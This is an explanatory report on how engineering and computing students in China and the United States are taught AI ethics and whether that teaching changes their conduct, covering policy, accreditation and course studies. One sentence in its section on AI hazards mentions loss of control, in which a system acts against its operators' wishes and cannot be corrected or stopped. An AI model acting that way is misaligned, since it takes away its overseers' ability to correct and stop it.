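# How engineering students are trained in AI ethics and whether it changes behavior

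## What AI ethics training is and what it is supposed to change

AI ethics training aims to help future builders of artificial intelligence notice, judge and act on harms their systems may cause. Universities in China, the United States and Europe offer it mainly to engineering and computing students, and it draws heavily on the older subject of engineering ethics. The two main formats are standalone ethics courses and embedded modules, which are short ethics units inside technical courses, such as an hour on skewed data in a machine-learning class. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026), a paper on engineering curricula, favors embedding, with students auditing models for bias in their machine-learning course, analyzing privacy while they design databases, and mapping who is accountable for what when they study software architecture. It also recommends exercises in which students attack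 an AI system to look for unsafe behavior and openings for misuse, then discuss what they found.

AI literacy overlaps with AI ethics training but is broader, and it concerns everyone who uses the technology. *Learning to Program Alongside AI* (2026), a study of German secondary school students, lists four domains that current accounts of AI literacy cover: understanding how AI works, applying the tools, assessing their output critically, and dealing with ethics. The European Union's AI Act uses the term for the skills people need to deploy AI with an informed awareness of its opportunities and possible harms. A literate user only needs to know that a hiring tool can be unfair, while the person who builds one has to find out whether it is unfair and act on the answer. University courses often don't teach students to do this. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) describes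 computing curricula that stress principles over applied judgment of risk. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) likewise finds that many courses list principles, and it calls for practice in reasoning about complicated situations instead.

Rules about cheating with chatbots are separate from AI ethics training. They cover honesty in a student's own coursework, and a student who follows all of them could still go on to release a harmful product.

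### From codes and disasters to AI

Engineering ethics developed around professional codes, in which engineering societies write down engineers' duties. The central ones are public welfare responsibilities, which require engineers to protect the people a technology affects. *The purposes of engineering ethics education* (Zhu, Marin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes such professional duties from personal ethics, the convictions that guide someone's life at home as well as at work. The distinction matters because a university would have little to teach if engineering ethics were only personal morality, which people form early in life. Some professional duties also would not occur to a decent person outside the profession. For example, engineers must keep to work they are competent to do, and must keep learning, because an out-of-date engineer can endanger the public. Yet engineering students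 have rated these duties as rather superfluous compared with fairness or not harming others.

Engineering ethics courses draw their cases from disasters. A teacher takes the class through the events and asks what the engineers should have done. The best-known case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers at the company that made its boosters had advised against launching in the cold. Zhu and colleagues mention it alongside the Rana Plaza factory collapse, the BP oil spill and Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. *How to Become an Ethical Engineer*, from the American mechanical engineers' society ASME, cites more recent cases, including the fraud at the blood-testing company Theranos and Boeing's quality problems.

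The older cases only partly prepare students for the hazards of AI. A model learns from data, so gaps and prejudices in the data become errors in the product that nobody wrote in. Large models are opaque, so an engineer who sees a failure may be unable to trace its cause. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, take actions that no person has reviewed. Outsiders can misuse a general-purpose model in ways its makers never planned for. Another worry is loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot correct or stop it.

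Responsibility also gets harder to assign. Doctors meet their patients, but engineers mostly work on small parts of large projects, far from the people affected, as Clancy, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards a Psychologically Realist, Culturally Responsive Approach to Engineering Ethics*. This can make it impossible to say whose decision caused the harm. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* adds that medical practitioners share aims, norms and ways of holding each other to account. AI practitioners lack these, so engineers have to turn principles into concrete mechanisms. One mechanism the paper proposes is to keep a named human answerable for the outcome, however autonomous the AI agent is.

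### The chain from rule to conduct

AI ethics training is meant to work in five steps. First, a government or an accreditation body, which approves degree programs against a published list of requirements, demands that the degree include ethics. Second, a university teaches it. Third, students learn something. Fourth, they later make better design decisions as engineers, meaning choices that shape a system, such as its data, error threshold, tests or release. Fifth, their conduct at work becomes safer over the years because they keep up safety practices, which find or reduce harm, such as documenting a fault or halting a release. Most of the difficulty is in transfer, the word educators use for applying something learned in class in a later and different setting.

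People who write training requirements tend not to explain how the training will lead to ethical conduct. Kalichman (2013), in *Why Teach Research Ethics?*, reviewed American rules on research ethics training and found that a 1989 National Institutes of Health policy began by stating that research must be ethical, but left readers to assume that the required instruction would make it so. A later policy, from 2000, aimed to promote responsible conduct, but it also only implied that education could do this.

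### Four things that have to go right

The American psychologist James Rest proposed in 1983 that a moral act depends on four processes, and that a person can fail at any of them. In plain words, they are noticing, judging, being motivated and carrying through.

In a hypothetical case, an engineer is testing speech recognition for a phone line that patients use to book medical appointments. Nine in ten callers have accents that are common in the training data, and the system misunderstands 5 percent of their calls, compared with 20 percent for the other callers. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 20 = 6.5 percent, which is below the team's limit of 8 percent, and the release is scheduled for Friday.

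An engineer who looks only at the 6.5 percent will see no problem. To notice it, she has to split the figure by group and recognize that the 20 percent represents sick people who cannot get through to a doctor. Rest calls this capacity "sensitivity." In *Promoting Ethical Development and Professionalism* (2008), Bebeau, who worked with Rest, says it includes the ability to take other people's perspective, trace consequences, and know which codes and rules apply.

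Next she has to judge which course is most justifiable. She could delay the release, go ahead with a human operator as a fallback, or go ahead and collect more recordings afterwards. According to Rest, people fail at this point by convincing themselves with elaborate arguments. She might reason that the group is small and that the next version will fix the problem anyway.

An engineer who concludes that a release should wait may still care more about her bonus or her team's reputation. Rest uses "motivation" to mean the weight a person gives to moral values when they compete with other values. Bebeau ties it to professional identity, or how far an engineer has made the profession's duties her own.

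Even a motivated engineer can fail to follow through. She needs persistence and a workable plan, which includes knowing whom to tell and what to do if her manager says no. Tact also helps. Pappas and Berne, in *Engineering Capabilities for Ethical Development*, recall that two nursing educators, Duckett and Ryden, wanted to add interpersonal skill as a fifth component for this reason.

Bebeau warns against reading the four as steps in a fixed order. The engineer might split the error rate simply because a checklist tells her to, and only then see that there is something to decide. (That is a point in favor of routines: they can put a problem in front of somebody who would never have gone looking.)

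The best evidence in Bebeau's article that these are four separate abilities comes from dentistry. Di You compared measures of all four in 120 dental students and found correlations between .004 and .26. Even at .26, one score accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation in another. But noisy tests would also produce low correlations, and the study measured carrying through by grading written case plans, so the true links may be somewhat stronger.

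Bebeau also examined 41 practitioners whom a licensing board had sent for ethics instruction. On tests of the four capacities, 38 of them fell short on at least one, though this figure would be more informative with a comparable one for dentists with clean records. Eight of the practitioners had provided specialist care below the specialist's standard, and all eight scored acceptably on noticing ethical issues but low on judgment. Some who had committed insurance fraud seemed less greedy than expected, because they had done it to get treatment for a patient. These differences make it unlikely that one kind of lesson would have helped them all.

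Clancy and colleagues object that Rest's model gives the most weight to reasoned judgment from principles, although psychologists have found that moral judgments also come from intuitions and that circumstances people barely notice affect what they do. Bebeau partly concedes this, allowing that an intuition may prompt the action and the reasoning may follow. The model is probably more useful as a list of ways people can fail to act morally than as an account of how their minds work, and course designers need such a list.

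### Knowledge, reasoning, intention and behavior

Studies of ethics training report four kinds of outcome and often don't distinguish them clearly. Our engineer has knowledge if she can explain how skewed data produces errors and what her professional code requires. She shows reasoning if she can defend a decision to delay in response to a vignette (a short invented dilemma). She states an intention if she ticks "I would speak up." Her observed behavior is what she did before Friday.

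Most of the evidence concerns reasoning, partly because there is a standard questionnaire for measuring it, the DIT-2. In *The defining issues test and the four component model*, Bebeau complained that most studies of professional education measure only judgment and so miss the rest of moral functioning. Results about reasoning are sometimes reported as if they settled a bigger question. An article from Santa Clara University, for example, concludes that ethics can be taught because students who took ethics courses tended to move up through levels of moral reasoning, but those findings support that conclusion only for reasoning.

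Attitudes are a similarly indirect measure of behavior. *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025) found that ethics training in computing was associated with a slightly higher opinion of ethics training (standardized coefficient 0.11), but found no clear link to valuing marginalized people's perspectives (0.08, p = 0.07). A good opinion of ethics training is weaker evidence of conduct than an intention is. Self-selection may also contribute to the association, since people who already care about ethics are more likely to choose ethics lessons or remember them.

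Pappas and Berne measured several outcomes separately for 84 University of Virginia students in a required ethics course, where the students scripted and rehearsed raising a concern with people above them. On seven-point scales, their confidence in speaking up rose from 4.18 to 5.36 and their intention to do so from 4.02 to 5.01. Their average score on simulated scenarios rose from 10.6 to 13.8 out of 20, and the share of written reflections with a concrete plan for taking a concern higher rose from 31 to 47 percent. Pappas and Berne acknowledge that there was no comparison group and that students may simply have learned what a good answer looks like. They also call the scenarios stand-ins for workplace conduct.

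Moral judgment only partially predicts moral behavior. Pappas and Berne cite reviews in which it explained roughly 10 to 15 percent of the variance in behavior, equivalent to a correlation between 0.3 and 0.4. That is respectable by the standards of psychology, but it leaves most of the variation in what people do unexplained.

### Whether teaching should aim at conduct

Some educators conclude that engineering ethics education has had the wrong goal and should aim for more ethical behavior. Clancy and Gammon (2021) argue in *The Ultimate Goal of Ethics Education Should Be More Ethical Behaviors* that only what engineers do affects the public, so a civil engineer's ethical knowledge means little if the building falls down. Clancy and Zhu (2023) add in *Why Should Ethical Behaviors Be the Ultimate Goal of Engineering Ethics Education?* that professional codes are mostly about conduct, and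 that even a virtue like honesty would be hard to value if it had no connection to telling the truth.

Evidence suggests that better moral reasoning does not reliably lead to better behavior. Professional ethicists, who presumably have the most practice at moral reasoning, do not appear to behave better than other people. In one study of engineering students, reasoning improved over two years while the students reported more dishonest behavior. Clancy and colleagues also cite a 1993 finding, which a later study reproduced, that people with relatively low or relatively high moral reasoning scores were the least likely to cooperate in a cooperation game.

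Clancy and Zhu call long-term behavior the ultimate goal of ethics teaching. They want teachers to use that goal to choose what to measure now, not to grade students on their future careers. Properly testing whether the teaching changes long-term behavior would mean teaching ethics to some students and not others, then following both groups through their working lives. This would be very expensive and unfair to the students who went without. Teachers therefore need proxies, and research has to show which ones predict conduct.

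The deeper objection is that a university should teach judgment and leave conduct to the graduate. Narvaez's *Integrative Ethical Education* describes the same long-standing split over the moral education of children, between those who want to instill good character and those who want to develop autonomous judgment. In engineering, critics argue that new technology creates situations no teacher can foresee, so drilling students in the right response is futile. They also argue that because people disagree about what is ethical, a teacher who picks one answer and trains students to act on it is being paternalistic.

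Clancy and Zhu answer the charge of futility by saying that a goal is different from a syllabus, so training can aim at better conduct without prescribing particular acts. They answer the charge of paternalism by saying that neutrality is itself a value judgment, and that engineering was never neutral because the profession exists to make the world better, or at least no worse.

The first reply seems right. Zhu and colleagues, who count action as one of six possible purposes of ethics teaching, also decline to prescribe even whistle-blowing, which they consider a last resort. The second is weaker, because someone can agree that engineering should serve the public and still not know whether the appointment line should open on Friday with a human fallback. If only the act matters, then nudging students toward it would be as good as persuading them, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. Zhu, Kim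 and Snieder (2024) go on to ask what ethical issues the teaching itself raises. The emphasis on *long-term* behavior is also a reason to care about judgment, since an engineer who does the right thing by luck or habit has little to go on when the next system fails in a new way.

AI ethics courses can avoid part of this disagreement by openly aiming to prevent conduct that hardly anyone would defend, such as an engineer never checking the error rate by group, or finding the 20 percent figure and keeping it from her manager. Reasonable people can differ over whether to release the booking line on Friday, so a course can leave that decision to the student's judgment.

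## What China requires and what its courses contain

Chinese universities began offering elective courses in engineering ethics around 2000. *Research on Engineering Ethics Education in China's Science and Engineering Universities* (Fan and Li, 2024) traces the subject back to a 1998 research project at Southwest Jiaotong University, which led to the country's first engineering ethics textbook. In 2016 China became a full member of the Washington Accord, under which national accreditation bodies recognize each other's engineering degrees. The accord expects graduates to be able to apply ethical principles and accept responsibility to society. China's firmest requirement dates from 2018, when engineering ethics became compulsory for professional master's degrees in engineering, which prepare students for practice rather than research.

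That rule does not cover many of the people who will build AI. Programmers who start work with a bachelor's degree and researchers with an academic master's have to take an ethics course only if their university requires one.

### From a national document to a syllabus

National policy reaches the classroom through the training plan, in which a Chinese university sets out a degree's aims, graduation requirements and courses. Teachers then write the syllabi. East China University of Science and Technology's plan for its AI degree, *人工智能专业教学培养方案*, aims to produce graduates with a good sense of engineering responsibility and professional ethics. Such an aim can lead to a whole course, an hour in another course, or no teaching at all. In *以科技伦理守住AI时代育人底线* (2026), an essay in China Education Daily, Leng Ming, a vice-president of Jinggangshan University, sensibly proposes checking whether the ethical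 demands have become workable training aims and graduation requirements.

Most of the national documents leave that step to the university. Hao He (2026) analyzed four of them in *Engineering Ethics Curriculum Development from an Engineering Philosophy Perspective*. One is a 2018 set of opinions on "New Engineering," the government's program for rebuilding engineering degrees around emerging technology. These opinions, which are separate from the master's-degree rule of the same year, tell universities to strengthen students' awareness of engineering ethics at every stage of teaching but do not set a required amount.

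The 2020 guidelines on ideological and political education made engineering ethics a main topic of political teaching in engineering programs, alongside craftsmanship and serving the nation through science and technology. The policy opinions on AI graduate training, also from 2020, come closest to AI ethics training. They call for "Double First-Class" universities, which the government has selected to develop into world-class institutions, to teach more research ethics in degrees that combine AI with another field. Research ethics is narrower than the ethics of building products, though the two overlap on matters such as where data comes from.

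China's 2022 opinions on science and technology ethics, the top-level policy in this area, make ethics education an important part of relevant degrees. They encourage universities to offer ethics courses but do not require them to. Accounts of the policy differ, even within Hao He's paper, where a coding table lists ethics as a "required course" and the text describes it as a core component of education in relevant fields.

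### Courses on AI and courses on AI ethics

China is moving much faster on teaching AI than on teaching AI ethics. The *"AI + Education" Action Plan*, which the Ministry of Education and four other government bodies issued in April 2026, aims to make AI a basic course at universities and encourages all students to master the subject. Universities are to write textbooks for different disciplines and add short courses on the newest techniques. By 2030, AI education should cover every stage of schooling.

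The plan has 16 numbered measures, and only two of them mention ethics by name. One calls for more research on AI ethics. The other lists ethics among the capabilities that developers should strengthen in AI models for education, so it concerns the models rather than the students. The plan's general aims include "AI for good" and the cultivation of moral people, and a teacher who wants to teach AI ethics could cite both. But a university could carry out the entire section on higher education without ever asking a student to judge whether a system is safe to release.

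Some introductory AI courses include a little ethics. In December 2024, Jiangsu province broadcast a free course of 12 class hours to students at all its universities. The official notice, *关于开设2024—2025学年第一期高等教育人工智能通识课的通知* (2024), lists four aims, the last of which covers privacy, responsibility and the effect of AI on jobs. According to the timetable, *2024—2025年度第一期人工智能通识课课表*, the first eight lectures cover the history, uses, algorithms and programming tools of AI, and include safety as one of several design principles. That leaves at most four lectures for ethics and everything else. Universities had to publicize the course and guide students to watch it on their own.

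The University of Hong Kong, which mainland education rules do not govern, has gone further by requiring every undergraduate who entered in 2025 or later to complete an AI literacy course before graduating. *国内外人工智能通识课程建设实践* (Fang, 2026), a comparison of university AI courses, describes 13 one-hour lectures plus small-group tutorials, covering basic knowledge, skills and ethics, with no programming needed. Engineering students take the course along with everyone else, so the teaching cannot rely on students knowing how to test a model.

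Chinese debate about ethics in universities often concerns students' own use of AI rather than the systems they will build. Leng worries at length about students who have a chatbot do their assignments, and Ren Shaobo, in *以伦理治理引领人工智能时代高等教育变革* (2026), starts his list of ethical problems with academic integrity and the outsourcing of thought.

### The 2026 rules on ethics review

Stronger pressure may come from the workplace. Ten government bodies published trial measures on the ethics review of AI in early April 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)* (2026) gives the adoption date as 20 March. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes an unofficial English translation of the final text.

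The measures cover universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies. Anyone in charge of an AI project that may endanger health, human dignity, public order, the environment or sustainable development must apply for review. The application describes the algorithm, the data sources, the testing methods and the people the system is meant for. It also includes an assessment of the ethical risks, a plan for monitoring and containing them, and a written promise to follow the rules. At least five members of an ethics committee, drawn from different fields, then meet to review the project. The committee must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. It has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or refuse, though it can take longer over complex cases. It generally reviews approved projects again within 12 months.

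Reviewers focus on human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. Under fairness, they ask how the team selected its training data and what it did to prevent discrimination. The engineer with the appointment line from the previous section would struggle to answer that without splitting her error rate by accent, so the form might prompt her to do so, as a checklist would.

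Some systems need a second review, by experts whom the government convenes. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, in *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), names three kinds:

- systems joining humans and machines that strongly affect behavior, emotions or health
- algorithms that can mobilize public opinion or steer social attitudes
- highly autonomous decision systems in settings where people could get hurt

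Follow-up checks on these projects generally happen at least every six months. A project can skip the second review if it already goes through another approval process that covers ethics, such as the one for generative AI services.

The measures appear to require an ethics committee only at universities and companies whose AI research involves ethically sensitive areas. Article 9 refers back to the general review rules in *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023), which make a committee compulsory for those organizations and let others decide according to their needs. Geopolitechs reads the requirement more broadly, as covering every university and company that develops AI. An organization without a committee can send its project to an outside service center, which may also sell it training.

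The measures require much less on education. Under Article 8, the state will "support" universities, companies and others in giving training on AI ethics, and "promote" the development of curricula and of ethics as a profession. The article sets no hours, credits or deadline. The law may therefore require an engineer to write an ethical risk assessment without requiring anyone to teach her how. Reviewers consider whether technical staff have suitable qualifications. If committees began to count ethics training among these, universities would have a reason to offer it, which no education policy has yet given them.

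The government has started to build some of the missing support. In May the industry ministry launched a pilot in provinces with national AI industry zones. Zhou (2026), in *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务先导计划启动*, reported that a national network would write training textbooks and hold a regular "ethics classroom" for the participating cities. Jiang (2026), in *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查*, reported that the ministry was organizing reviews in several cities by late August. These efforts serve people who carry out or undergo reviews, but students may benefit later if the textbooks are used in degree courses.

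On 27 November 2026 a national society for science and technology ethics opened at Fudan University in Shanghai, with education and training among its tasks. The 2022 opinions required its creation, as Wen Jinghua and Fan Xianglong note in *推动科技向上向善 中国科技伦理学会成立* (2026), so that part of the policy took more than four years to carry out.

### What students get

Beijing Institute of Technology has one of the better-documented engineering ethics courses. It is compulsory, lasts 16 hours and carries one credit. Fan and Li date the university's compulsory teaching of the subject to 2013, five years before the national rule for master's students. The course covers basic concepts, principles for handling ethical problems, responsibility, the fair distribution of benefits, and the environment. AI is not among the topics they list. Students compete in debates set in simulated engineering situations.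 The teachers come from several departments, including computer science and automation.

Dalian University of Technology has run an online course called "Science, Technology and Engineering Ethics" since 2012, which includes case videos. It covers academic honesty, engineering accidents, and the ethics of both conventional and high technology, which would include AI. Fan and Li chose both universities as examples of success, so the typical course is probably less thorough.

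Hao He's study covers more ordinary teaching. It uses 34 syllabi from 12 universities, all compiled in 2025, together with slides, textbooks and student assignments. The universities range from elite general institutions to regional ones. The study included courses with "engineering ethics" in their title or stated aims. It may therefore underestimate embedded teaching, because it would miss an hour on ethics in a machine-learning course unless the syllabus listed ethics among the course's aims.

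The goals in most of the syllabi are for students to master ethical norms and gain a sense of responsibility. Courses usually cover theory, then principles, then cases. The cases are old. The Challenger disaster is used often, while AI, gene editing and data governance get little space. Some courses include a Chinese case, the South-to-North Water Diversion Project, which carries water to the country's dry north, but they tend only to describe it. In class discussions, students usually establish what happened, decide who was responsible and check whether those people followed the rules. They seldom have to assess a risk themselves or choose what to do before the outcome is known, as they will have to at work.

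Instructors teach mainly by lecture and base most of the grade on exams and term papers that test whether students remember and understand concepts. This exercises part of judgment, one of Rest's four capacities. Hao He found few tools for assessing whether students notice ethical problems or can weigh competing values.

The study also includes interviews with three teachers and nine students, all of whom had completed an engineering ethics course. A doctoral student in intelligent manufacturing said that students put their time elsewhere because ethics was worth one credit and leniently assessed, while a core course was worth three or four and had strict exams. One of the engineering teachers said that planners often cut ethics first when they need room for a new technology course. Adding AI courses could therefore reduce the ethics teaching that is meant to prepare students for AI.

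A master's student in AI had taken a course that explained utilitarianism in detail. When he later had to choose whether to use an open-source dataset that gave excellent results but might have problems in its sources, he did not know how to decide. A computer science student wanted less writing about robot ethics and more practice. She suggested that students who design a robot's workflow should also have to report on how it would affect workers' safety and mental health, and whom it might exclude.

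Few teachers could run such an exercise. The philosopher among the three said she often struggled to explain technically why a model amplifies bias, which kept the ethical discussion shallow. An engineer could spot the risks in a design but could not organize a discussion of the values at stake. Hao He reports that universities give teachers little credit for interdisciplinary work, though having the two teach together seems an obvious remedy. The paper proposes keeping a compulsory core course and adding embedded modules, workshops on new technology, ethical assessment within student projects, and virtual simulations.

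The study is good evidence that these problems exist but poor evidence of how common they are, because Hao He does not report how many syllabi mention AI or rely on exams. Two people independently coded the first seven documents and agreed on 87 percent of the coding, which is somewhat reassuring, though the figure does not account for agreement by chance. Hao He acknowledges the small sample, the single year, and the absence of administrators and working engineers from the interviews. Syllabi may also leave out some of what is taught, since a good teacher may discuss recent news without adding it to the syllabus.

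Fan and Li sent questionnaires to 369 science and engineering students at one university and got 338 usable replies. Like Hao He, they found outdated cases, little variety in teaching, a lack of outside teachers and weak institutional support. A survey at one university proves little about China as a whole, but the agreement makes it less likely that the nine students Hao He talked to were unusually dissatisfied.

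### Political education and the unity of Dao and Qi

China officially treats engineering ethics as part of ideological and political education, which universities teach both in separate classes and within ordinary courses. The ethics course at Beijing Institute of Technology is a designated national model for this kind of teaching. Its political content is mostly about ecology, and much of it would fit in an environmental ethics class in any country. The course presents this material under the official development slogans of innovation, coordination, green growth, openness and sharing.

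Supporters see the link between ethics teaching and national strategy as a strength. Hao He thinks it gives ethics a deeper role in forming students' values, and considers such a close link rare in other countries. Official backing has some value because planners readily cut the subject. Ren argues more broadly that universities should settle whom technology serves before they worry about managing tools.

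An engineer's duty to the public sometimes means opposing a project the government wants. Students who have learned to treat serving the nation and protecting the public as one duty have had little practice with such conflicts. The water diversion case could give them some if teachers asked who gained water and who was left worse off. Critics accuse ethics teaching in general of paternalism, and that criticism is stronger when the state supplies the approved answer.

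The review rules are similarly ambiguous, listing public order alongside health and dignity among the things that AI may endanger. Geopolitechs finds their criteria broadly in line with those of the OECD and the European Union, with more weight on control. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, translated the earlier draft as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, and the translation's introduction states more bluntly that the committees are there to confirm that technology neither endangers lives nor undermines the social order led by the Communist Party. It is reasonable to review an algorithm that can sway public opinion either to protect people or to protect that social order, but an engineer would look for different faults in each case.

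"The unity of Dao and Qi" is a much older idea and need not involve any of this politics. In Hao He's account, Dao stands for ethical principles and Qi for the things engineers make, and the principles are already present in the making. Choosing training data would then be an ethical act from the start, with no separate stage for adding ethics. Supporters value the idea because it gives Chinese teachers a basis in their own tradition for teaching a subject that arrived largely through Western theories. The idea also implies that ethics belongs inside technical courses and projects.

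The idea is of limited use as a guide to teaching, though. It doesn't help the master's student decide whether to use his dataset. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* also favors embedded ethics, but without drawing on the idea, and Hao He thinks other countries share the main problems, including marginal status and old cases. The syllabi also make little use of the idea. The computer science student who wanted a risk report in her robot project was asking for roughly the kind of teaching the idea supports, and her university could provide it with or without the philosophy.

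## What the United States requires and what students receive

The United States has no national counterpart to China's compulsory ethics course for engineering master's students. Most of the outside pressure on universities to teach ethics comes from ABET, a nonprofit that accredits individual degrees in engineering and computing and represents the country in the Washington Accord. ABET reviews a degree only when the university asks it to.

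### What ABET requires

ABET's main requirements are student outcomes, which describe what students should know and be able to do by graduation. Its *Criteria for Accrediting Engineering Programs* (2025), which governs reviews in 2026–27, lists seven. The second requires students to be able to design solutions that take public health, safety and welfare into account. The fourth requires them to be able to recognize ethical and professional responsibilities and make informed judgments that consider engineering's effects on the economy, the environment and society. The fourth of the five outcomes in ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs, 2026* similarly requires students to recognize their professional responsibilities and make judgments "based on legal and ethical principles."

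These outcomes match two of Rest's four capacities, noticing and judging. Programs do not have to show that their students would put public safety ahead of a bonus, or that they could escalate a concern their manager had rejected.

ABET requires an accredited engineering degree to include at least 30 semester credit hours of mathematics and basic science and 45 of engineering topics (one credit is usually an hour of class a week for a semester). ABET sets no minimum hours for ethics and prescribes no particular courses in any subject. Computing degrees must cover the effects of computing on individuals, organizations and society, but the time spent on this could range from an afternoon to a semester.

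ABET's requirements are deliberately loose, which Weichert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *‘Do I Have to Take This Class?’*, trace to changes in 1997 that shifted the emphasis from what universities taught to what students learned. There is a good case for this flexibility. Compulsory hours can be wasted, as some of the Chinese students in Hao He's study found, and a university with a strong philosophy department may reasonably teach ethics differently from one that builds it into design projects. Weichert and colleagues still wonder whether ABET should be more prescriptive and add ethics to the content it requires of computer science degrees, alongside algorithms and programming languages.

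Very little of what ABET requires concerns AI. The engineering criteria have sections for about 30 specialties, none of which is AI, and the extra requirements for computer science don't mention it either. Accredited data science degrees, however, must cover whether data are representative, the legitimate use of data, and algorithmic fairness. Their graduates should therefore have encountered problems like the appointment line's uneven error rate, though computer science graduates might not have.

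The 2023–24 version of ABET's computing outcome, which Weichert and colleagues quote, also required graduates to take account of diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. ABET has since dropped those words. Teachers can still treat unequal error rates as an ethical problem, but they can no longer cite that requirement in support.

### What a program has to show

ABET's *Accreditation Policy and Procedure Manual (APPM), 2026-2027* explains how a review works. The university first writes a self-study report on how the degree meets each criterion. A team then visits, normally for three days, interviews students, teachers and administrators, and looks at graded student work. The team also wants evidence that the program has measured each outcome, that students have attained it, and that the program has made improvements. For the ethics outcome, a program might offer marked essays on the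 Challenger disaster, or scores from a final design project in which students had to discuss risks to the public. Either could be acceptable, since ABET lets each program choose its measures.

ABET can act when a program's evidence is poor. A program that fails a criterion has a "deficiency" and may eventually lose its accreditation. One that barely meets a criterion has a "weakness," and ABET typically checks within two years whether the program has fixed it. A program with neither can go six years before its next full review, which is a long time in AI, given that ChatGPT did not exist six years ago.

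ABET keeps its correspondence with universities confidential and publishes only whether a degree is accredited, so employers and other outsiders can't tell a strong ethics program from a barely adequate one.

The review also does not require programs to measure graduates' conduct at work, the last step in the chain from rule to behavior. Each program must publish educational objectives, which describe what its graduates should attain within a few years of leaving. The program must show that these objectives suit its mission and the people it serves, and that it reviews them periodically, but it does not have to find out whether any graduate attains them.

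### New criteria for AI degrees

ABET has been preparing its first criteria for degrees in AI and machine learning. CSAB, the society that leads ABET's work on computing degrees, took responsibility for AI in October 2024, and ABET published a draft a year later. In July 2026 ABET's computing commission approved a revised version (CSAB, 2026). The final vote was due on 6 November 2026, and the criteria would take effect in fall 2027 if they passed.

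CSAB's *Approved and Proposed Computing Criteria Changes* (2026) contains the revised text, which would require students to take at least 42 credit hours of AI and computing. These hours must cover seven fundamental topics, the last of which is "Secure, ethical, and responsible AI." The 2025 draft had "Ethics and responsible AI," so the revision added security. It also requires graduates to be able to evaluate AI systems, where the draft had only "design and implement." Requiring evaluation may help the public more than including the word "ethical," because engineers find out that a system fails some of its users by evaluating it. But the criteria don't specify what responsible AI includes or how long to spend on it, so a lecture on principles might satisfy them as well as a lab in which students test a model for bias.

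The criteria would also exclude many students who specialize in AI, because they apply only to degrees with AI, machine learning or a similar term in the title. For *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S*, Muzny, Ithier and colleagues (2026) searched the websites of 569 universities, which produce 86 percent of American computer science graduates. They found 73 AI majors by April 2026, up from 62 at the end of January. They also found 118 concentrations, in which students take a group of AI courses within an existing degree. A computer science student with an AI concentration would normally come under the computer science criteria.

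Another proposal would add "the responsible use of artificial intelligence" to the skills and tools that students in every accredited computing degree must learn, though ABET will not take final action before fall 2027, according to CSAB (2026). The wording seems aimed at programmers who work with AI tools, and using a coding assistant responsibly is a different skill from building a responsible product. A companion proposal may be more useful. It would define professional responsibilities as obligations to individuals, organizations, society and the environment, expressed through established codes of ethics. A program could not then easily satisfy the ethics outcome with lessons on workplace etiquette.

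### What the computing societies recommend

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the IEEE Computer Society and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) give more detailed advice in their joint guidelines, *Computer Science Curricula 2023* (Kumar, Raj and colleagues, 2024), which computing teachers call CS2023. CS2023 divides computer science into 17 areas and recommends 270 core hours of material that every graduate should know. It allots 18 of those hours, or about 7 percent, to "Society, Ethics, and the Profession" and 12 to AI. Programs that want more depth in ethics can add another 14 hours.

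The ethics area has 11 units, which include ethical analysis, professional ethics, privacy and sustainability, as well as communication, intellectual property and the history of computing. If the 18 core hours were divided evenly, each unit would get less than two hours.

CS2023 also places ethics inside the technical areas. Twelve of the other 16 areas have a unit on ethics or social effects (in computer architecture, the unit is about sustainability). The AI area's unit, "Applications and Societal Impact," is one of only five AI units in the core. Software engineering has no such unit, which is odd because that is where students learn to test systems, and testing is how a team would catch many of the harms AI can cause.

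Amruth Kumar, who co-chaired the project, explained this spread in IT Brew's *Why Prof Amruth Kumar wants to make ethics unavoidable in computer science* (2024). He conceded that one person may not be able to change the culture of a company with 200 programmers. But if all 200 are thinking about ethical issues, he argued, the company is more likely to address those issues than if a lone chief ethics officer comes in after the fact.

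Universities don't have to follow the guidelines. Muzny and colleagues found no documentation of any university applying them to its whole curriculum. ACM has accepted for consideration a suggestion to increase the core hours for AI in the next edition.

### What universities teach

In *Mapping Required Ethics Education in Computer Science*, Barkhuff and Zegura (2026) studied a random sample of 100 American computer science bachelor's programs at public and nonprofit universities, including the small colleges that earlier surveys left out. They found that 55 percent required computing ethics, either as a standalone course or as part of another course. With a sample of this size, the true figure could be about ten points higher or lower. They call ABET accreditation a major driver of these requirements, along with how much research a university does. That may overstate ABET's influence, because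 departments that seek accreditation might have taught ethics anyway.

Standalone courses are less common. Weichert and colleagues read the degree requirements of 250 universities worldwide. Of these, 145 were American, most of them heavily engaged in research. The table shows the results for the American universities.

| Standalone computing ethics course | Public universities (106) | Private universities (39) |
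|---|---|---|
| Required | 45% | 26% |
| One way to meet a specific requirement | 6% | 15% |
| Elective only | 14% | 23% |
| Not offered | 35% | 36% |

Higher-ranked universities were no more likely to offer a computing ethics course. Of the 26 American universities in the world's top 100 for computer science, 14 offered none, compared with 5 of the 17 ranked between 100 and 200. These groups are small, and the study did not count embedded modules, such as those in Harvard's Embedded EthiCS program.

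Of the 66 AI majors whose requirements Muzny and colleagues could analyze, just over a third required a course on the ethics of AI, as did just under a quarter of the 87 AI minors. Some of the other programs may cover the subject elsewhere in the curriculum.

Where requirements exist, they vary widely. The engineering school at the University of California, Los Angeles, has required a course called "Engineering and Society" for about 20 years. One of the course's founders recalls in AIChE's *An Ethics and Society Course for Engineering Undergraduates* (2025) that a colleague's duties included helping it meet ABET's criteria. Johns Hopkins requires its computer science students to take a course on the ethics of AI and automation. At Stanford, a course on ethics, public policy and technological change is one option for meeting a broader engineering requirement on technology in society.

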